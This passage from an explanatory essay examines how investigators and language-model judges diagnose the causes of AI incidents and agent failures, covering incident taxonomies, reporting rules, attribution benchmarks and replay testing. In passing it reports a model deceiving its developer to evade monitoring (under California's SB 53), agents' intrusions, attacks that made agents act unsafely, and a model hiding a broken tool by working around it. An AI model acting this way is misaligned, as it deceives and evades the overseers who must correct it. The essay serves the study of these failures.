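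Most people who study AI incidents have none of these records and rely on news articles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, uses a classification called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) to infer technical causes from such articles. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) explains how GMF works.

1. The annotator records the system's goal, such as face recognition, which news reports usually mention.
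2. She looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, to see what technology those systems used.
3. She infers the likely technology in the new case, with help from experts.
4. She infers the likely technical causes from the report, the experts and the causes that annotators gave for similar incidents.

Each label comes with a passage from the report and a level of confidence. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to the incident, and a "potential" failure as one that "probably contributes". In an early trial on 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor found that 51% of the labels were only "potential". The annotators attached an average of 3.8 technical causes but only 1.2 goals to each incident.

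The confidence levels are useful because they let readers separate near-certain labels from educated guesses. However, the method's last step can repeat earlier errors. If annotators wrongly blame the data in several early cases, the next annotator will find a pattern of data problems and may wrongly blame the data again. The Post Office made a similar mistake when it treated earlier convictions as evidence that Horizon worked.

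Ezell and colleagues criticise the database's classification of an incident in which a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database listed the cause as "distributional bias", which roughly means that the system had learned from a skewed set of examples. They argue that investigators with more information could identify the cause more precisely, for instance by finding out whether the instructions given to human raters had led to biased feedback in training.

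The label may be right, but the same remarks could have come from any of the four causes. The examples may have contained too much abuse, or the developers may have rewarded lively answers without penalising insults. A filter may have failed, or users may have coaxed the chatbot into repeating slurs. A news article quoting the remarks would look much the same in every case. An investigator would need the data documentation, the raters' instructions, the filter's logs and the full conversations to tell which cause was responsible.

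"Distributional bias" is a common finding in the AI Incident Database, which lists it as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. Anyone who counts both labels to estimate how often biased data causes harm is therefore including some cases where annotators only thought it the most likely cause.

Labels can also be correct but too broad. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and others in which the same model of self-driving car has two accidents. In the first, another vehicle brakes unexpectedly, and in the second, the car misidentifies a stop sign. A database could list the same harm and technical cause for both accidents, although engineers would have to fix different things.

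### What official forms ask about cause

Governments have begun to design forms for companies to report incidents directly, which could provide information that news articles lack. Sidhu and colleagues compare draft templates from the European Commission with a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

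| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support the reporting duties in the EU AI Act | To give countries a common framework | To set out the contents of a future mandatory scheme |
| Questions about cause | What went wrong and what the likely cause is, with definite root causes left to the final report | Whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
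| Information about the system | Product identifiers and software versions | How people used it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents on the system, the model and the data |

Suppose the supplier of the hospital program that ranked patients by cost had to complete each form. The supplier could write on the Commission's form that the program had ranked some healthy people above sicker ones and that it was still investigating. It would have to report more on the OECD form, including failures in the data, the model or the wider system. But none of the OECD categories that Sidhu and colleagues mention clearly covers a wrongly stated objective, so the supplier might file the cost target under "data" or "model". CSET's data documentation could be the most revealing, because it might show that the label was cost.

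The Commission has a reason to ask for little information at first. Once the Act's duties apply to a system, Article 73 gives the provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days in other serious cases. A company required to name a root cause within two days would often have to guess, and might then defend its guess. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

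In California, whether a company has to report an incident can depend on the cause. The state's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. One kind is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It can count even if nobody has been hurt. The developer therefore has to do part of the diagnosis, deciding whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, before it knows whether it must report. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

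### Can language models find the cause?

A long agent run can produce more text than a person could reasonably read, so researchers are testing whether language models, which they call judges in this role, can diagnose failures instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The judge reads a run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that would have made the run succeed if corrected. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Judges that read the log gradually were better at finding the step, while finding the agent seemed to require seeing the whole conversation.

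Later benchmarks are larger or use longer logs. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew which step caused the failure. Benchmarks labelled by people are much smaller. *CatchBench* (2026) lists three, with 170, 200 and 204 runs.

The next table gives results from two studies. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on part of Who&When Pro and on two other benchmarks, AFTraj and Aegis. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested judges on longer logs. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each benchmark measures something different.

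| Benchmark | What the judge has to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text-game runs | The faulty step | 58.8% (GPT-4.1) |
| AFTraj | The first faulty turn | 62.0% (a classifier trained for the task) |
| Aegis | Exactly which agents were at fault | 20.7% (GPT-4.1) |
| TRAIL | Both the place and the type of each error | 20.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| TELBench | The earliest harmful passage | 24.2% (GPT-5.5) |
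| MegaRCA-Mix | The type of the first error that mattered | 0.608 out of 1 (Opus 4.8) |

Some of these judges are older models, and newer ones may do better. But an organisation that acted on such answers without checking them would often fix the wrong thing.

Raj and colleagues think that judges do badly on long logs because they settle on a plausible explanation too early. They therefore tell the judge, over several rounds, to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not yet read. On MegaRCA-Mix, where the typical log has about 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words), this raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, however, the two instructions worked equally well, and on short logs, extra rounds often led judges to abandon correct answers. The researchers work for Scale AI and tested their own method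 on their own set of 50 failures, so others still need to confirm the result.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some high scores are weak evidence of diagnostic ability. In the text-game runs from Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Xu and Gao found that a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, located the error 99.7% of the time. Judges trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

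Errors that researchers insert may also differ from those that agents make on their own. On AFTraj, the trained classifier found 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error mostly came from different sorts of task, which may explain part of the difference. Post-mortems usually concern natural failures, so the 30.9% is probably a better guide to the classifier's performance in practice.

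Scoring methods can reward blaming everybody. Aegis's lenient measure gives partial credit for naming some of the right agents. Labelling every agent faulty scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming everybody scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Post-mortems that list every conceivable factor have the same weakness, since they are almost certain to include the cause but don't help anyone choose a repair.

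Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, question whether most failures have a decisive step. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. Many of the agents failed by handing the customer to a human when they could still have finished the task. The researchers replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 (11%) contained an action that made success impossible.

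When replay can't confirm a step as the cause of a failure, the benchmark by convention labels the step where the agent gave up. A rule that always blames the last step therefore matched the official label between 67% and 96% of the time on the benchmarks examined. On failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance, so blaming the last step will often match the label without identifying a cause.

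Most of these benchmarks also cover less than a post-mortem does, because they test whether a diagnosis can find where in a run an agent went wrong, not whether it can tell if the agent's instructions were right or its training data adequate. MegaRCA-Mix comes closer. Raj and colleagues want a diagnosis to assign the fault to a component, such as the model, the software around it, its environment or the program that grades its work. A faulty grader counts as a misstated objective in the sense used here.

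### Replaying the run with one change

For an AI agent, an investigator can carry out the but-for test by replaying the failed run in four steps:

1. Restore the agent and everything it was working on to the moment before the suspected cause.
2. Continue without changing anything, to check that the copy behaves like the original.
3. Restore it again, change one thing, and continue to the end.
4. Repeat both versions several times if chance affects the result, and compare how often each fails.

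Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that before researchers blame an agent's failure on something earlier in its run, they should run a test of whether the failure would have happened without it (an executed counterfactual). Their main argument is that someone who reads a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. For example, one well-known catalogue of agent failures lists failures to verify work as a type of error but also reports that they are frequent in successful runs.

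Counting cases does not solve this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the attacks that made agents behave unsafely arrived through replies from online services. This share mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, since 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack this way. It does not show that service replies are especially dangerous. A count of labels in an incident database could mislead in the same way.

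An experiment that changes one condition at a time can make the cause of a failure much clearer. In one study, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt began with a clean copy, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work. Another study gave models identical false statements and changed only the apparent source. The models corrected the statements far more often when the source seemed to be a user, a tool or a memory than when the statements appeared as the model's own thoughts.

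Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 5 and fails at step 9. If an investigator removes the deletion from the agent's record of events but leaves the file missing, she tests only whether knowing about the deletion affected the agent. To test the deletion's whole effect, she has to restart the agent from a point before step 5.

### When the copy is not the same

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how a replay can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each five times. They used a fixed set of actions instead of an AI model, which could have added variation. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

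The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong position, so comparing the copies with one another could not reveal the fault. Once the researchers saved the position too, all 24 matched the original. They want anyone who relies on a replay to report how closely an unchanged copy matched the real run.

This standard would be hard to meet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 41 papers on agent failures and found that between one and three, depending on who classified them, restored a working system partway through and let the same agent continue. Exact replay may be impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers, but an investigator can still compare failure rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither of their own experiments meets their standard. In the experiment with restored copies,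 the final results never differed from the original, so it is unclear how often a small mismatch would change a diagnosis.

Requiring a replay still seems reasonable when a company blames a specific event in an agent's run and can rerun it. The requirement can't cover every post-mortem, because some situations can't be recreated, such as that of a government department in February 2015. It would also be a mistake to discard a diagnosis just because nobody could replay the event, since documents can show what officials knew, and a comparison between servers can be as good as an experiment.

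At least one company already uses replay routinely. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles customer service for food delivery at Meituan, a Chinese company. When reviewers confirm that a conversation went badly, Meituan looks for the cause before it retrains the model. Where feasible, it replays the conversation, varying the model, the written policy and the tools one at a time. It sends wrong policies back for revision and broken tools to engineers, and retrains the model only for the model's own errors. The system also allows for the possibility that the reviewers were wrong and the agent did nothing improper.

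Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The drop is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the company identified the right cause, since retraining could have helped even if some diagnoses were wrong.

### Leaving the cause open

Meituan keeps a label for cases with several causes or an unknown one. Without it, staff would have to pick a single cause for every doubtful case, and mistakenly blaming the model would be dangerous. Jiang and colleagues warn that the model could learn to work around a broken tool, hiding the fault from the engineers who should repair it.

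Some evaluations of agents allow a failure to have no label or several. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a judge reviews failed runs by agents that operate a computer and may leave the category blank if the evidence is insufficient. Of 1,505 failures, 242 (16%) remained unlabeled, even though people reviewed uncertain cases. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers recorded the earliest mistake that the evidence supported as the main cause of each of 263 failures, and added secondary labels for separate problems in testing or repair. Failures can then be counted by main cause without losing the information about other causes.

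The earliest mistake is not always the most useful one to repair. At Knight Capital, the earliest mistake would be the 2003 decision to leave unused code on the servers, but an automatic limit on orders would also have protected the firm against many other faults. An organisation that would rather not find the cause can also use "unknown" as a convenient answer. That answer is more credible if the investigator names the missing record and explains which possible causes it would have helped to tell apart.

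### Who writes the post-mortem, and what do they gain?

The organisation that ran or built the system usually holds the records, so it often writes the first account of what happened. It may also have to pay for the harm. The table shows who is likely to benefit from each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Who may prefer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated objective | The supplier | It delivered what the customer ordered |
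| Software bug | The customer and its managers | The supplier has to make the repair, and the policy can stay |
| Unrepresentative data | The developer | It can promise better data without reopening its choice of objective |
| Operators' choices | The supplier and senior managers | The product and the rules can both stay as they are |

Injured people have interests too, since they may get more compensation by blaming whoever can best afford to pay. None of these interests proves that a diagnosis is wrong, but if an account blames the party its author would have chosen to blame, someone else should check it.

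Several of the cases fit this pattern. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, Australia's Department of Human Services treated Robodebt as a technical problem, and Meta blamed an outside supplier for an agent's internet access. Ezell and colleagues observe more generally that developers have "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally", and that outsiders cannot check reports kept inside a company.

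Interested parties can also reach conclusions that are unwelcome to them. The manufacturer of the hospital software repeated the critical analysis on millions of its own patients' records, confirmed the problem and helped to correct it. Anthropic first attributed its agents' intrusions mainly to a faulty test set-up, then searched more records, disclosed a fourth incident and added faults in the models' behaviour to its explanation. We cannot tell from a handful of well-known cases how often this happens.

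An organisation can reduce the influence of these interests without handing over the whole investigation. Meituan's reviewers don't see quality scores or which version of the model produced a conversation. An outside model does the reviewing, so the customer-service model never evaluates its own work. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the system itself, if necessary at the developer's offices. Investigators could then repeat the company's replay or test an explanation the company had not considered, provided the company still had the version of the model that caused the harm.
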